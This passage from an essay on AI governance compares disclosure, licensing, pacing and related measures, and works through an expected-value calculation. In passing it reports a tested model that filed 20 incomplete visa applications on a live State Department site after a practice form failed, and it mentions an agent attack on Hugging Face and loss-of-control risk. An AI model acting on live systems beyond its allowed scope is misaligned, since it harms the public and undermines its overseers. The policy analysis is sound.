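- **It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm.** A ban on releasing a model falls on the company and its honest customers, although a criminal would do the damage.
- **It bypasses normal governance.** An official acts through an emergency declaration or executive order, without the usual democratic checks.

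This is a sliding scale, so an extraordinary measure can still be right, but its supporters need a stronger case. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves rate voluntary testing before release as low on the scale and export controls on chips as modest. Applying their criteria to the measures in this debate gives roughly the following results.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal governance? |
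|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about internal models | Slightly; companies must report but can carry on | Little; the company using the model does the reporting | Not if a legislature requires it |
| Whistleblower protection | No; it limits retaliation, not research | No | Not if a legislature requires it |
| Published safety cases | Partly; the company must argue in advance that a use is safe | Little | Not if a legislature requires them |
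| Licensing | Yes | Yes, if the danger is misuse by customers | Only if officials impose it without a statute |
| Pacing | Yes | Partly; careful companies slow down too | Yes under emergency powers, no under an act of Congress |
| Total research transparency | Yes | Yes; every company gives up its research secrets | Not if legislatures approve it |

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the test for cases of misuse, in which one party builds a tool and another uses it to do harm. Internal use is different because the company builds the model, runs it and is responsible for what it does. A rule that made companies contain their own agents would hardly burden innocent parties, and it would no longer be purely precautionary after the attack on Hugging Face. A cap on research computing would still be precautionary, because nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion.

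Safety cases are the hardest measure to classify under the diffusion view. Narayanan and Kapoor think analysing risks in advance suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to know before people use a system. This is a serious objection to requiring approval of a safety case before a company may proceed, which amounts to a licence, but a much weaker one if the company only has to write and publish the case, because readers can learn from a bad argument.

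The table also shows how much depends on who imposes a measure. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Incident reporting is one of the mildest forms of oversight, and Kapoor and Narayanan support it. But a demand from the White House has none of the definitions, limits or appeals that a statute could contain. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were far more extraordinary, since officials acted alone, before any demonstrated disaster, and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

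Kapoor and Narayanan also ask anyone who wants extraordinary measures where they would stop. If a government may block one release, may it also ban open-weight models, or stop researchers from moving abroad? Plan A does answer this by describing its limits in detail, but its critics, including Séb Krier, object to the answer.

### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of the CSET workshop that July, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

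Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. None of them expected it before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon, and they doubt that a laboratory could produce it without a long period of learning from the real world.

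The joint essay's policy proposals cover most of what the fast-takeoff camp had asked for in 2024. All five say that the law or some other authority should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and at the end, before release. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. Developers, they say, should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe, which would be close to safety cases, and governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.

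Both camps also agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They say current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres and technology companies. A company that let AI agents run its research without supervision would be ignoring both camps' advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion, but they agree with the others that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They all say that governments should watch for it, and that information about capability trends, safety techniques, test results and incidents should reach the public quickly.

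The essay does not settle how often companies should report, which figures they should give, or what officials should do if the figures look alarming. It does not recommend licensing or pacing. Its authors also still disagree about alignment, since the *AI 2027* group expects every safeguard other than alignment to fail against superhuman AI and Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

Legal scholars have read the original essay in much the same way. A review in Jotwell, which publishes short appreciations of recent scholarship, says that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement and try to give early warning of its effects. They expect AI capabilities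 to keep improving quickly and accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but they think resilience is the most neglected defence and should become the central one.

### Could even disclosure be premature?

A more sceptical reader could accept the diffusion view and still oppose a disclosure mandate. Toner and colleagues come fairly close to this position when they warn about strict legal requirements, but they object to rigid law rather than to disclosure itself.

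Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports a stronger objection. They warn that regulation tends to fix categories before anyone knows which ones matter, and "internal deployment" might be such a category. Companies already blur it by using public models for private research, so a law written around it could produce years of reports about a distinction that no longer means much. The burden would also grow if a legislature later lowered the threshold to cover small firms. And because reports give officials something to act on, a sceptic who fears political control of AI may oppose even a reporting requirement.

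These worries are reasonable, and the events of 2026 make the last one hard to dismiss. They count most against detailed, permanent questionnaires. A short report from the handful of companies with the most capable models, under a law that expires unless Congress renews it, would avoid most of these problems. Waiting also has a drawback on the diffusion view, because officials who learn nothing about AI in the meantime will be no better able to choose the right categories later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning, so although they say regulators should focus on the use of AI and leave its development alone, they make an exception for transparency.

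### An example with numbers

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how someone who thinks a fast takeoff very unlikely could support disclosure and oppose pacing. Suppose a fast takeoff could lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A disclosure law costs $50 million and, if a fast takeoff happens, lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A pacing law costs $500 billion in delayed benefits and lowers that chance by 20 percentage points.

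The expected benefit of each law is

chance of a fast takeoff × reduction in the chance of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe.

At a 1% chance of a fast takeoff, disclosure is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion, which is 20 times its cost. Pacing is worth 0.01 × 0.20 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion, which is 4% of its cost.

| | Disclosure law | Pacing law |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $500 billion |
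| Expected benefit at a 1% chance of fast takeoff | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected benefit at a 30% chance | $30 billion | $600 billion |
| Chance at which benefit equals cost | 0.05% | 25% |

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely will therefore want both laws. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not if the present race continues. That estimate is well above the probability at which pacing becomes worthwhile on these figures.

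Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole exercise. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. The result for disclosure holds despite much of this objection, because the law would be worthwhile even if the chance of a fast takeoff were as low as 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% estimate. The result for pacing is less stable, because it also depends on how bad we think the catastrophe would be. If it were human extinction and we counted that as 100 times as bad, pacing would be worthwhile at a 0.25% chance, and the person who started at 1% would have to support it.

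The calculation also assumes that each law does what its supporters intend. Pacing might instead do more harm than good, by handing the lead to a less careful country or giving officials a power they abuse. Disclosure might help a rival. But the calculation includes no benefit from disclosure if progress stays gradual, although reports could still expose weak monitoring or a theft of model weights. It also doesn't show who pays, and it treats a restriction on freedom as a dollar cost, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

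It also treats the two laws as separate, one-time choices, but a government can require disclosure first and use what it learns to decide about pacing. If two years of reports raised officials' estimate of a fast takeoff from 1% to 30%, pacing would become worthwhile on these figures. The reports would be much less useful if they arrived too late for Congress to act on them, so the value of starting with disclosure depends on how quickly a government could pass a law after reading them.
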